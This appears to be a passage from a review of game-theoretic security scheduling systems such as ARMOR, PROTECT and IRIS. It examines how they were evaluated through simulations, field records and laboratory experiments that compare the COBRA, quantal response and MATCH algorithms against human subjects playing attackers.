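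People also misjudge random schedules produced by others. A Coast Guard user asked whether PROTECT had a fault, because in 60 days it had not scheduled a patrol to start at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. If 60 patrols each start at an hour chosen uniformly at random, about two of the 24 hours should go unused on average. Someone writing the schedule by hand might well have filled the gaps and made the start times easier to predict.

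Jain and colleagues simulated how much an observer could gain from the old patterns in Los Angeles. The police had one checkpoint for five roads, and each target had a random value from 1 to 10. A simulated attacker watched for up to 100 days and used simple pattern recognition to predict the next checkpoint. Over 100 trials, the game-theoretic schedule gave the police a higher average reward than either a strict cycle or a random schedule that never repeated a road on consecutive days. The simulation doesn't isolate the benefit of avoiding patterns, however, because the game-theoretic schedule also put more checkpoints where the stakes were higher. The researchers also chose how skilled the attacker was.

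A record of real checkpoints shows what an observer in Los Angeles would have seen. Pita and colleagues list how often ARMOR used each of five checkpoints during the same shift in two different weeks. The percentages fit 21 placements a week:

| Checkpoint | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 |

An attacker who watched only during the first week might have concluded that checkpoint 4 was never used. This makes the schedule hard to exploit but also undermines ARMOR's assumption that attackers know the coverage probabilities.

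In Boston, Shieh and colleagues compared actual patrols before and after PROTECT, counting visits to each area by day of the week. Before PROTECT, patrols were few on one day and peaked on another, and the more valuable areas did not consistently get more visits. Afterward the weekly low point disappeared, and the more valuable areas got more visits throughout the week. The Coast Guard had redrawn the patrol areas in the meantime, and the published graphs omit the exact counts for security reasons. The data still show that patrols followed the new plan and lost an obvious weekly pattern. They don't show whether any attacker had noticed the old pattern or responded to the new one.

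### Calculations and simulations

Taylor and colleagues propose a framework for evaluating security systems that compares types of tests by their accuracy, their cost and what they measure. The tests include mathematical analysis, computer simulation, laboratory studies, operating records, exercises at the real site and expert judgment. They rate mathematical analysis as high in accuracy and low in cost, and exercises in which a "red team" of security professionals probes the real defenses as low in accuracy and high in cost. Accuracy here largely means precision and repeatability, so a calculation can be accurate in this sense and still rest on a false assumption about the attacker, while a realistic exercise may happen only once and be unrepresentative.

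Most of the published numbers come from calculations. Using data from the Los Angeles dog patrols, Jain and colleagues calculated that the police would average 1.11 points with three dogs on the optimized schedule and −1.47 with six dogs assigned uniformly at random. For the air marshals, Tsai and colleagues used real flights but made-up payoffs. Across the whole region, a uniformly random schedule scored 19 percent lower than IRIS, and a schedule weighted by flight value scored 9 percent lower.

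All of these comparisons assume an attacker who best responds, so the optimized plan could not have lost. They show how large its advantage is if that assumption holds. The same applies to the test of GUARDS, which Pita and colleagues ran on 20 randomly generated games with 10 areas each. Only the plan that anticipated evasion earned a positive average reward, but every attacker in the test could evade security activities in exactly the way that plan expected.

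Sensitivity tests vary a model's assumptions. For ARMOR, Pita and colleagues changed the probabilities of two attacker types and found that the optimal strategy hardly changed as long as each probability stayed between 10 and 90 percent. Taylor and colleagues quadrupled the police's assumed losses from successful attacks. The strategy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed only slightly with two.

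The second result is less reassuring than it looks, because with a single attacker type the optimal coverage in games like this one depends only on the attacker's payoffs. Errors in those payoffs can do much more harm. At the eight gates, if the attacker's reward at gate 5 were 2 instead of 1, a perfectly rational attacker would open that unguarded gate, and the defender would get −5 instead of the predicted −0.25. Taylor and colleagues warn that changes in payoffs can arbitrarily change the optimal schedule.

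They also tested the convention that attackers break ties in the defender's favor. In the dog patrol game with up to seven dogs, they compared it with choosing randomly among tied targets and with choosing the tied target that hurts the police most. The police's payoff hardly changed. Unfavorable tie-breaking reduced the defender's payoff far more in the eight-gate game, so this result is specific to the payoffs used for Los Angeles. Perhaps those payoffs made the game nearly zero-sum, with the attacker's gains close to the police's losses. The test covered only exact ties, not attackers who choose a slightly worse target.

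The simulations for PROTECT did include such attackers. Shieh and colleagues compared its plan, built for λ = 1.5, with the DOBSS plan against quantal attackers whose λ ranged from 0 to 6. Without any other errors, PROTECT's plan earned more throughout the range from 0.5 to 4 that the Coast Guard considered plausible. The researchers then added three kinds of error, averaging over 200 random samples each time:

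- **Patrols that miss their targets.** Crews may get called away, so the actual coverage differed from the plan by up to 0.1 or 0.2. PROTECT's plan did better at every λ tested. The DOBSS plan leaves several targets tied as the defender's worst, and a random shortfall is likely to hit at least one of them.
- **Attackers who misread the coverage.** Errors of the same size in the attacker's observations increased the advantage of PROTECT's plan. In a zero-sum game, an attacker whom such an error draws away from the best target helps the defender.
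- **Wrong payoffs for the attacker.** Random errors in these payoffs raised the defender's earnings under both plans, with PROTECT's plan still ahead.

The last result depends on treating Boston as zero-sum. A maximin plan guards against the attacker who does the most damage, so an attacker who wants something else can only do less damage. In a game that is not zero-sum, as at the eight gates, a mistake about what the attacker wants can leave the defender much worse off. All the simulated attackers also followed quantal response, so the tests show that PROTECT can tolerate a wrong value of λ, but not that terrorists choose targets by anything like this rule.

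### Experts, arrests and mock attackers

Security officials who used the systems praised them. The director of the Los Angeles airport police said that ARMOR "makes travelers safer", and an assistant chief told a congressional committee that the airport was safer than it had been eighteen months earlier, partly because of ARMOR. In an outside review, transportation security experts called ARMOR a key part of the airport's defenses. The Air Marshal Service evaluated IRIS itself and concluded that the program met its requirements, but disclosed no details.

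Taylor and colleagues value expert opinion because experts can consider the whole defense, including parts outsiders cannot see, and would probably notice an obvious flaw. But experts cannot say how much a schedule reduces risk, and they may disagree with each other. Jain and colleagues also infer that officers thought ARMOR's schedules were good because they chose not to modify them, but the officers could equally have made that choice because accepting a schedule is easier than changing it.

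*Evaluating Deployed Decision-Support Systems for Security* (Tambe, 2011) cites a Government Accountability Office report on the air marshals. The report cannot provide a more independent view of IRIS because it dates from January 2009, nine months before the service began to use the system.

Arrest records are more concrete but hard to interpret. Jain and colleagues report that police at checkpoints in Los Angeles detected 4 drug offenses in the fifteen months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full year. In January 2009, they found firearms in seven stops. But a larger security budget had also allowed the police to run several checkpoints a day instead of one, and the checkpoints now moved during the day. ARMOR or either of these other changes could have increased the number of finds, and Jain and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from them.

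The number of finds depends on how many people try to get through and what share of them the police catch. Better checkpoints raise that share but may discourage attempts, so a successful schedule could produce more finds or fewer. No one knew how many weapons got past the checkpoints, either. Taylor and colleagues suggested comparing arrests at checkpoints with arrests by other means over the same period, but the police considered those statistics too sensitive to share. In any case, a driver with drugs in the car is not the attacker in ARMOR's game, who studies the coverage probabilities before choosing a road.

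To approximate such an attacker, the Coast Guard set up an Adversarial Perspective Team, which assessed the port of Boston as people with ties to al-Qaeda might see it, given their known intentions, skills and resources. The team compared how well patrols deterred an attack before and after PROTECT and found an improvement, but Shieh and colleagues give no figures.

This is the only evaluation of the four systems that asked people to consider the actual site as terrorists would, but the team was not independent. Its advice had helped persuade the designers to adopt quantal response, and it had given boat crews new patrol guidance. Shieh and colleagues credit the guidance and PROTECT together with improving patrols. Crews reported more illegal activity without additional boats, and one industry partner said "the Coast Guard seems to be everywhere, all the time". The effect of the schedule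 cannot be separated from that of the guidance in these reports.

### When almost nobody attacks

Measuring deterrence would require counting the attacks that the patrols prevented. A long period without an attack is only slight evidence that the patrols work. Suppose an airport can expect an average of one attack every ten years. The chance of five years without an attack is then about 61 percent if a new patrol schedule has no effect, and about 78 percent if it halves the risk.

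An experiment could in principle switch between the old and new schedules and compare the results. Taylor and colleagues consider this impractical at best and unethical at worst, since it could mean deliberately providing weaker security on some days. Jain and colleagues add that attackers respond to the policy they have observed over time, so a police force that alternates between two schedules has committed to a third policy. The attackers' reaction to it would not show how they would respond to either schedule used permanently.

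A game can predict deterrence if it gives attackers the option of staying home. In one of ARMOR's test games, one of the two attacker types stayed home once the police had two checkpoints. But that prediction depends on the value the experts assigned to staying home compared with attacking, and there is no observed behavior to check their estimate against. Deterrence may also just move the attack. Taylor and colleagues count it as a success for ARMOR if an attacker avoids the airport and chooses another target, which is reasonable for the airport police but not for the country.

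Publicity could help deter attackers. Television stations, newspapers and *Newsweek* covered ARMOR, and Taylor and colleagues argue that this coverage does not weaken the system, because it was designed on the assumption that attackers know the policy. But attackers can learn from news reports only that the checkpoints are random, not how likely a checkpoint is on each road. The game's predictions depend on those probabilities, and none of the evaluations shows that a real attacker tried to estimate them.

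Tambe argues that evaluators should look for the best of the available schedules rather than ask whether a system is perfect. By that standard, the case for ARMOR and PROTECT over the old schedules is strong, because the old schedules had patterns that an observer could exploit. Choosing between perfect best response and quantal response is harder, since both produce random schedules that favor valuable targets. Which one works better depends on how attackers actually choose. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ARMOR had been compared only with simple alternatives, and that comparing it with stronger ones might require other kinds of evidence. They also point out that nobody had measured ARMOR's costs or any extra delay for travelers.

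Credit card companies can judge their fraud detection more easily than security agencies can judge their defenses against terrorism. Fraud is common, investigators can often tell afterward which transactions were fraudulent, and a company can run several detection methods on the same data. None of these conditions holds for terrorism, but some other uses of security games, such as ticket inspections on trains and patrols against poachers, are closer to fraud detection because the defender sees at least some of the responses.

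## Laboratory tests of the predicted best response

In a laboratory, researchers can fix a policy, show it to people and record every response, which nobody can do with attackers at an airport. Pita and colleagues did this in their 2010 paper, which also contains the two-by-two game used earlier. They had 218 students play 2,960 games as attackers against plans from DOBSS, two simple baselines (maximin and a uniformly random plan), and a new algorithm called COBRA. COBRA allows for people departing from the predicted best response by settling for a choice that is nearly the best or by misjudging where the guards are.

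### The pirate game

The task works like the eight-gate game and is modeled on the same airport, where ARMOR schedules the dog patrols. Three pirates guard eight doors, and the student chooses one door to steal from. The screen shows both sides' rewards and penalties.

Pita's doctoral thesis, *The Human Element* (2012), describes the procedure in more detail. The players were engineering students at the University of Southern California, and 81 percent of the 178 in the main experiment were men. They played in a campus office with no time limit. Each started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents a point, but could not lose more than $3. On average, they took home $13.09.

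Pita and colleagues used four payoff structures and designed three of them so that small departures from the predicted choice would hurt the leader. If the follower picks the worst of the tied doors under the DOBSS plan, the leader's payoff is −4.56 in the first structure, −4.21 in the second and −3.16 in the third. The third structure has the same payoffs as the eight-gate game in the earlier sections. The fourth is zero-sum.

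The experiment also varied how much the students knew about the pirates' plan. Each observation showed which three doors the pirates guarded in one round. Some students chose a door after no observations, others after 5 or 20, with a list of past observations to consult. In the fourth condition, called "unlimited", students saw each door's exact coverage probability.

Forty students played each combination of payoff structure, plan and observation condition. The researchers scored each choice by the leader's expected value at the chosen door, so where the pirates happened to be that round did not affect the averages. Students given no observations knew nothing about the plan, so the researchers could score the same 40 choices against every plan.

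### Allowing for near-best choices

COBRA (Combined Observability and Rationality Assumption) assumes that the follower may choose any ε-optimal action, meaning any action whose expected value to the follower is within ε of the best available. It rates each plan by whichever of these actions is worst for the leader, and it does not estimate how likely each one is. This makes it a robust method, which limits the loss from unpredicted responses without a full model of them.

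The table compares the DOBSS plan for the first payoff structure with the COBRA plan for ε = 2.5. Payoffs list the reward first and the penalty second. The follower's values come from the payoffs and coverage before rounding.

| Door | Follower's payoffs | Leader's payoffs | DOBSS coverage | Value to follower | Value to leader | COBRA coverage | Value to follower | Value to leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
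| 1 | 1, −2 | 1, −5 | 0 | 1.00 | −5.00 | 0.07 | 0.79 | −4.58 |
| 2 | 9, −4 | 4, −8 | 0.58 | 1.38 | −0.97 | 0.63 | 0.80 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 5, −3 | 2, −1 | 0.45 | 1.38 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 3.30 | −0.36 |
| 4 | 6, −3 | 3, −6 | 0.51 | 1.38 | −1.38 | 0.58 | 0.80 | −0.79 |
| 5 | 7, −3 | 4, −5 | 0.56 | 1.38 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 1.85 | −0.36 |
| 6 | 1, −2 | 1, −1 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.07 | 0.79 | −0.86 |
| 7 | 10, −4 | 5, −7 | 0.61 | 1.38 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 2.26 | −0.36 |
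| 8 | 3, −3 | 2, −7 | 0.27 | 1.38 | −4.57 | 0.37 | 0.79 | −3.69 |

Under the DOBSS plan, six doors tie as the follower's best choice. The leader's predicted value of 0.39 depends on the follower choosing door 7. Door 8, another of the tied doors, leaves the leader with −4.57. Door 1 has no guard, so a student who chooses it is certain to get one point. That student gives up only 0.38 points, worth less than six cents, but the leader loses 5.

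The COBRA plan halves the coverage of door 3, where the leader loses only one point from a theft. Door 3 is then worth 3.30 to the follower, and most of the freed guards go to doors where the leader would lose more. Only doors 5 and 7 come within 2.5 points of door 3's value to the follower, and all three doors are worth −0.36 to the leader. A theft at door 1 or 8 would still be a large loss for the leader, but the follower now has to give up 2.5 points to choose either door. This protection lowers the leader's predicted value from 0.39 to −0.36.

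A larger ε gives the leader more protection because COBRA counts more doors as possible choices, but the predicted value can only fall or stay the same. Once ε exceeds twice the largest payoff (20 points here), every door counts and COBRA produces the maximin plan. If ε is zero and the follower sees the coverage correctly, COBRA gives the same result as DOBSS.

### Allowing for mistaken beliefs about coverage

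The second departure is anchoring, a tendency to stay close to a starting belief despite evidence against it. Pita and colleagues draw on psychological experiments in which people who know nothing about a set of possible events start by treating them as equally likely and are slow to change that belief. In the pirate game, players would start by believing that the pirates guard all doors equally often.

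If the leader plays action i with probability x_i, an anchored follower believes the probability is

x′_i = α/|X| + (1 − α)·x_i

where |X| is the number of actions the leader can choose from, here the 56 ways to place three pirates at eight doors. At α = 1, the follower believes that all placements are equally likely, and at α = 0 the belief is correct. In terms of coverage, the follower mixes the true figure for each door with 3/8, the coverage under an even spread. With α = 0.37, for example, a door that never has a guard seems to have one about 14 percent of the time.

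COBRA uses the mistaken probabilities to work out which doors the follower will consider near-best, and the true probabilities to calculate what the leader would earn at those doors. The program needs twice as many yes-or-no variables as DOBSS, but in tests it usually ran about as fast. High values of α made it faster.

Pita and colleagues considered modeling an attacker who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. They preferred anchoring because they thought the psychological evidence favored it, and because a police force would not know which days an attacker had watched. The anchoring formula needs only a rough idea of how much the attacker has seen.

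### Five students in forty

In the first payoff structure, the DOBSS plan had a predicted value of 0.39 but a realized value of −2.19, even when the screen showed the exact coverage. Only five of the 40 students (12.5 percent) chose Door 7, the only choice at least as good for the leader as DOBSS predicted. That is the share expected if students picked one of the eight doors at random.

That share alone does not show that the students reasoned badly. A student who reasoned perfectly but picked at random among the six tied doors would choose door 7 only one time in six, so most of the misses could come from the convention that followers break ties in the leader's favor.

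The size of the loss is harder to explain. The leader averaged −2.19, which is worse than the −1.02 expected from an even split among the tied doors and the −1.51 expected from random choice among all eight, although the students had no reason to harm the leader. To produce that average, at least 12 of the 40 students must have chosen door 1 or door 8. Both would appeal to a cautious player, since a player who picks door 1 cannot lose and door 8 is the least likely to be guarded of the doors that have any chance of a guard. Door 8 is also a best response, so one cannot tell from the average how many students made a mistake.

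The maximin plan would have protected the leader better. It makes every door worth either −1.63 or −1 to the leader, so the leader's average could not have fallen to −2.19, whichever doors were chosen.

The best result came from a COBRA plan with ε = 2.5 and α = 0.37, which averaged −0.33 for the leader, compared with a predicted −0.30. Five doors were each worth −0.30 to the leader, and 38 of the 40 students chose one of them. The average implies that the other two chose door 6 and that nobody chose door 1 or door 8. Door 1 still offered a guaranteed point, but door 3 now offered more than three points on average. The leader gained by lightly guarding a tempting door where a theft did little damage.

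Pita and colleagues also compare how often students made a choice at least as good for the leader as predicted, which was 95 percent of the time under the COBRA plan and 12.5 percent under the DOBSS plan. This comparison favors COBRA because five of the eight doors met that standard under its plan and only one did under the DOBSS plan, so random choices would have scored 62.5 percent and 12.5 percent. The difference between predicted and realized value is a fairer test. The prediction was off by 0.03 points for the COBRA plan and 2.58 points for the DOBSS plan.

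In the second structure, the plans ranked similarly but the prediction was less accurate. A COBRA plan with α = 0.54 had a predicted value of 0.09 but an actual value of −1.08 when students saw the exact coverage. Fewer than half of the students made a choice as good for the leader as predicted. In the combined data from the first two structures, the COBRA plans with these fixed values of α did significantly better than every other plan after 5 observations, after 20 observations and with exact coverage (p ≤ 0.033).

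### Where DOBSS won or tied

In the third structure, the eight-gate game, DOBSS did significantly better than all the other plans when students saw the exact coverage (p ≤ 0.036). After 5 or 20 observations, its results did not differ significantly from COBRA's.

DOBSS did best here even though its prediction was wrong. It predicted that students would choose gate 4, but only a quarter did. Its average payoff was about −1.5, compared with the predicted −0.21. That is worse than the −1.2 expected if students had split evenly among the tied gates, and close to what quantal response implies at λ = 1.

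COBRA lost because its protection reduced the leader's payoff more than the departures it was meant to prevent. With α = 0, its predicted value was −1.66, below what DOBSS earned. The researchers' other plan for this condition, with α = 0.75, left gate 6 unguarded, so a student who read the screen was certain to gain 3 points by choosing it, while the leader lost 3.

Pita and colleagues then tried α = 0.5 with 40 new subjects and obtained −1.35, slightly better than DOBSS. A better COBRA plan may therefore exist, but this is weak evidence for the method because they chose this α after seeing the first results and the margin was only 0.15 points. A police force could not adjust its plan this way before the attack it wanted to prevent.

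In the zero-sum structure, DOBSS, maximin and COBRA with α = 0 all produce the same plan, whatever the value of ε, because a follower who chooses a less than optimal response can only help the leader. When the screen showed the exact coverage, this plan did better than the COBRA plans that assumed anchoring. There is therefore a strong case for guarding against near-best choices when a small sacrifice by the follower can greatly reduce the leader's payoff, but none when the two sides' interests are exactly opposed.

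### Profiting from what followers have not seen

Protecting against near-best choices limits the leader's losses, while planning for anchoring lets the leader exploit the follower's false beliefs. The leader guards the doors an uninformed person will choose and leaves other doors unguarded.

In the second payoff structure, a student who believes guards are spread evenly sees doors 1, 4 and 7 as the most valuable, and no other door comes within 2.5 points of the best. At α = 1, COBRA therefore stations the three pirates permanently at those doors. The leader earns 4 or 5 points from each student who chooses one of them, as 25 of the 40 students with no observations did. The leader averaged 0.70 points with this plan, compared with −1.46 with COBRA at α = 0.

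The predicted value was 4, so the plan earned more than three points less than predicted, even under the conditions the researchers designed it for. The other 15 students went to unguarded doors. One of these is door 2, where the leader loses 10 points and the student gains 5. Door 2 is also the best response for anyone who knows where the pirates are, and a single observation is enough to learn this because the pirates never move.

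Because the game is zero-sum, one such plan does worse for the leader as followers learn more. With α = 0.75, COBRA guards door 4 about 73 percent of the time and leaves door 6 open. A follower with the assumed bias thinks door 4 is worth about 4 points and door 6 about 1.3, but door 4 is actually worth about half a point and door 6 a certain 3. The leader gets −0.50 on average from a student who chooses door 4 and −3 from one who chooses door 6, while the maximin plan guarantees about −1.5.

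After five observations, this plan did significantly better than every other plan in the test (p ≤ 0.005). It did worse than maximin both after 20 observations and when the screen showed the exact coverage. The students' choices changed in a similar way in the third structure, where the plan with α = 0.75 relies on followers choosing one of the three doors with the highest rewards. About half of the students chose one of those doors after zero or five observations, but only 20 percent did after 20 observations and 25 percent with exact coverage.

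The leader can thus profit from anchoring only while followers have not learned the policy, whereas commitment can steer followers only if they know the policy and respond to it. Followers who have watched for long enough can exploit a plan that relies on anchoring. A defender who does not know how long an attacker has been watching therefore takes a large risk by assuming strong anchoring (a high α).

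The results with no observations fit anchoring but do not show that it was the cause. The average payoff rose with α in all four structures, and COBRA with α = 1 significantly outperformed DOBSS in the first three. But a student who ignored the guards and chose the largest rewards would have made much the same choices as one who believed the guards covered all targets evenly. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask students what coverage they expected.

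Anchoring also doesn't explain why intermediate values of α did best in three of the four structures when students saw the exact coverage. In theory, α should be zero in that case, as Pita and colleagues had expected. They confirmed the pattern with 40 more students, each of whom played 12 games against plans with other values of α. Very high values did badly because they made the plans nearly deterministic, which the students exploited.

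Pita and colleagues suggest that people have trouble evaluating plans that spread the guards thinly over many doors, and so choose less predictably. A moderate α concentrates the guards somewhat, which may make the options easier to compare. If so, α helped for a reason unrelated to the bias it was meant to represent, and its success in this condition is not evidence that people misjudge probabilities shown to them on a screen.

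### How far the results carry

The researchers set the two parameters partly by hand. They chose ε = 2.5 because it produced plans that differed from both DOBSS and maximin and left three or four doors within range. For the first two structures, they estimated α from trial experiments by checking whether results after 5 or 20 observations were closer to those with no information or full information. For the other two, they picked α = 0.75 for 5 observations and 0.25 for 20. The estimates for 20 observations were 0.03 in the first structure and 0.41 in the second, so the amount of observation alone does not determine α.

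The payoffs also favored COBRA, at least in the first three structures, because the researchers had looked for games in which small departures do great harm. Choosing such games is a sensible way to expose a weakness in DOBSS, but it does not show how often that weakness occurs in real security problems. Pita and colleagues conclude that their methods could improve security at Los Angeles airport, where DOBSS was in use. The experiment supports this only if the airport's payoffs resemble those in the first two structures. As the previous section described, unfavorable tie-breaking made almost no difference in the test with payoffs from the airport's dog patrols.

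Some of the statistics need care as well. For the conditions in which students had some information, the researchers used a test that drops the highest and lowest fifth of the values before comparing averages. This makes the comparison less sensitive to outliers, but the outliers can include the rare, very damaging choices that security planners worry about. Each student also played up to 14 games, so the groups that faced different plans overlapped.

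Small stakes may have made near-best choices more common. Under the DOBSS plan in the first structure, choosing door 1 instead of a tied door cost a student less than six cents on average, too little to make careful calculation worthwhile. An attacker planning a single operation has far more reason to compare targets carefully, and may have months to do it and several colleagues to help.

Pita defends using students to stand in for terrorists by citing research that finds terrorists to be psychologically normal and fairly deliberate planners. Normal people have limited attention and make errors, so Pita argues that experiments with the general population can reveal something about terrorists' choices. The research makes it less likely that terrorists choose arbitrarily, but it doesn't show that they make the same errors as students, or errors of the same size. Pita also cites evidence that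 terrorists tend to avoid risk, and proposes testing future plans on risk-averse people. Risk aversion could make DOBSS perform worse in the first structure, because two of the three doors it guards least, doors 1 and 8, are the ones where the leader loses the most.

Later work has adopted the anchoring formula without testing it further on people. *Anchoring Theory in Sequential Stackelberg Games* (Karwowski, Mańdziuk and Żychowski, 2019) extends it to games in which each side moves several times. The paper cites the formula's earlier success as one reason for choosing it, and evaluates how quickly and how well different algorithms solve the resulting games. By 2012, an algorithm based on quantal response had already outperformed the version of COBRA that allows only for near-best choices.

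## Laboratory contests between response models and robust methods

In 2011, Yang and colleagues published the first version of an algorithm that beat COBRA, and in 2013 they published a much larger test. They fitted response models to people's choices and computed the best plan against each model, whereas COBRA guards against every near-best choice. Their quantal response plan performed best, but a new robust method soon beat it, and a revised response model then beat the robust method.

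### Prospect theory and quantal response

Subjects played the eight-gate game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They received 50 cents plus one cent per point, and learned only at the end whether their choices had succeeded. The researchers tested ten plans for each of seven payoff structures, and at least 80 people played each of the 70 resulting games.

Three of the payoff structures came from the pirate game that students had played. Yang and colleagues picked the other four from 1,000 random structures, which they had sorted into four groups by features such as the ratio of rewards to penalties. All three pirate game structures fell into the same group, so the student experiment had covered a narrow range of games.

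One of the models was prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe choices between gambles. It holds that people feel a loss about twice as strongly as a gain of the same size, and that they misjudge probabilities in a regular way. A gate with coverage x, reward R and penalty P then has the value

π(x) · V(P) + π(1 − x) · V(R).

With the standard parameters, V(C) is C^0.88 for a gain and −2.25 · |C|^0.88 for a loss. The function π turns each probability into the weight people give it, so a 5 percent chance of meeting a guard counts as about 12 percent and a 95 percent chance of avoiding one as about 82 percent. The model predicts that everyone picks the gate with the highest value. Yang and colleagues also tried parameters fitted to their own data, and robust versions that, like COBRA, allow for near-best choices.

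Their other model was quantal response. They set λ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that made the observed choices most probable. The 0.76 in the earlier examples came from the students' choices in the pirate game, and 0.55 came from a preliminary online experiment with 80 subjects.

In the main experiment, 67 percent of choices differed from the predicted best response and 71 percent from the choice that prospect theory predicted. Ties explain little of this, because most of the plans left one gate strictly best. The most likely gate under quantal response is always the best-response gate, so that prediction was also wrong 67 percent of the time. But quantal response matched the spread of choices far better. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted and actual shares of choices as the square root of the summed squared differences. The distance was 0.76 for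 best response, 0.81 for prospect theory, and 0.22 or 0.23 for quantal response, depending on λ.

In one game, most of quantal response's gain in accuracy came from not predicting that everyone would choose the same gate. Under the quantal plan for the first payoff structure, gate 4 was worth 3.85 points to the subjects and no other gate was worth more than 2.90, yet only 30 percent chose gate 4. A prediction that everyone would choose gate 4 has a distance of 0.79 from the actual choices, compared with 0.32 for a prediction that all eight gates are equally popular and 0.21 for quantal response.

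Quantal response also missed a preference in this game that looks like more than random error. Gate 6, worth 2.77 points with a penalty of 2, drew 33 percent of the subjects, while gate 7, worth 2.90 points with a penalty of 9, drew 9 percent. Prospect theory describes a dislike of large losses, so it may have performed poorly because Yang and colleagues paired it with an all-or-nothing choice rule. They did not test prospect theory's values together with quantal choice.

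The quantal plans for λ = 0.76 and λ = 0.55 also both earned significantly more than maximin in all seven structures and significantly more than DOBSS in six. They beat COBRA in five, counting differences significant at the 10 percent level, and COBRA never significantly beat them. The two values of λ produced similar results, so estimating λ precisely hardly mattered in these games.

Those subjects knew the coverage, but in *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games*, Pita, Yang and colleagues (2011) showed people only five past placements of the guards. They also added COBRA's anchoring formula to the quantal model. They concluded that quantal response was still potentially the better method, even when subjects had so little information.

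### Gates that nobody was expected to open

The most damaging errors came from gates that the models predicted followers were unlikely to choose. In the second payoff structure, gate 6 offers the follower a reward of 1 and a penalty of −10, so it looks like a poor choice, but the leader loses 6 points if a theft occurs there. The table compares six plans, using the standard parameters for prospect theory. The coverage and the subjects' choices come from Yang and colleagues' published results, and the values are calculated from the payoffs.

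| Plan | Coverage of gate 6 | Value of gate 6 to follower | Subjects choosing gate 6 | Leader's average over all gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOBSS | 0 | 1.00 | 8% | −0.15 |
| COBRA | 0 | 1.00 | 14% | 0.13 |
| Prospect theory | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9% | −0.85 |
| Robust prospect theory | 0.07 | 0.23 | 9% | −0.16 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | 0.16 | −0.76 | 2% | 1.27 |
| Maximin | 0.45 | −3.95 | 0% | −0.20 |

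Under COBRA's plan, gate 2 was worth more than 3 points to the follower. Gate 6 was worth 1 point, too little for COBRA to treat it as a near-best choice in this game, so COBRA left it unguarded. One subject in seven chose gate 6 for the certain point. The quantal plan covered gate 6 only 16 percent of the time, but that was enough to make it a bad gamble, and almost everyone avoided it. Gate 6 alone accounts for about 0.8 of the 1.1 points by which the quantal plan beat COBRA.

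Maximin also protected the gate, but this left coverage weak elsewhere. It gave the leader an expected payoff of about −0.2 at every gate, including those that subjects chose most.

COBRA and robust prospect theory protect a group of near-best gates and give almost no weight to the others. Yang and colleagues found similar losses in two other payoff structures. Across the whole experiment, 35 percent of choices fell outside COBRA's protected group.

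Quantal response gives every gate some chance of attack, so it is less exposed to this problem, but it can still underestimate that chance. In the same payoff structure, the quantal plan left gate 8 unguarded, and 21 percent of subjects took the certain point there, compared with the model's prediction of about 7 percent. The error did little harm because the leader loses only one point from a theft at gate 8.

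Yang and colleagues therefore added a term for the gate with the least coverage. As fitted, the term makes that gate about twice as likely to be chosen as the subjects' expected value alone would imply. They tested the change on four new payoff structures with 80 subjects. In two of them, the original quantal plans gave the least coverage to a gate where the leader would lose many points from a theft. One such gate had coverage of 0.13 and a penalty of −9 for the leader, and was worth only about a third of a point to the follower. More than 10 percent of subjects chose these gates under the original plans and nobody did under the revised plan, which earned significantly more. In the other two structures, where the leader would lose only one point at the least-covered gate, the original and revised plans did about equally well.

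The researchers chose the structures to show this contrast, so the experiment does not measure how often it occurs. It does show a problem with fitting a model and then optimizing against it. People are drawn to empty gates, and the optimizer decides which gates are empty, so a flaw that barely affects the model's average accuracy can determine the outcome once the plan relies on it.

### MATCH: limiting the loss from each mistake

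*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) introduced an algorithm called MATCH, which replaces COBRA's cutoff with a sliding limit. MATCH looks for the plan with the highest value to the leader when the follower best responds, but accepts only plans that meet a condition at every other target:

leader's loss ≤ β · follower's loss.

Both losses are measured from the payoffs at the follower's best response. If a follower gives up 2 points by choosing a different gate, a leader with β = 1 can lose at most 2 points as a result. At an exact tie the follower gives up nothing, so the leader cannot lose anything either. A very large β removes the limit and gives the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, while β = 0 gives the same worst-case guarantee as maximin.

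In the eight-gate game from the first section, the DOBSS plan leaves gate 5 empty. With β = 1, the MATCH condition raises the coverage of gate 5 to about 0.25, three times what the quantal plan assigns. An attacker who opens gate 5 instead of the intended gate now gives up about 2.3 points, and the defender loses the same amount. This protection lowers the plan's predicted value from −0.25 to about −1.17.

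MATCH requires the follower's payoffs but no estimate of how often people make each mistake. It protects the leader least against choices that greatly reduce the follower's own payoff. It is far faster to compute than the quantal plan, whose optimization problem can have many local solutions.

Pita and colleagues compared the two methods in 8,823 games played by 363 online subjects. On the four newer structures from Yang and colleagues, the plans were very similar, and MATCH did significantly better in two. The researchers then chose 100 new structures, ranging from games where the two plans nearly coincide to games where they differ greatly. They set β to 1 without tuning and λ to 0.75. MATCH earned significantly more in 42 structures and the quantal plan in 6, with no significant difference in the other 52.

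The paper counts those 52 as cases in which MATCH did at least as well. That is too generous, because only 25 to 42 people played each game, so a difference could easily go undetected. The 42 wins against 6 are better evidence, and they clearly favor MATCH.

A statistical test rejected the quantal model's predicted distribution of choices in 83 of the 100 structures. A wrong value of λ could have caused this, so the researchers took 15 of the structures that MATCH had won and fitted λ separately to each. The estimates ranged from 0.01, which implies almost random choice, to 1.39. When the two methods were compared again, MATCH still won in 8 structures and drew in 7, and the test rejected the quantal model in all 15.

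The rematches used games that the quantal plan had already lost, so they are not a fair comparison of the methods in general. They do show that a better λ was not enough to make the quantal plan succeed where it had failed. The estimates of λ also ranged widely, so a value that a police force borrows from an experiment may be far off for its own targets.

### SUQR: changing what the follower values

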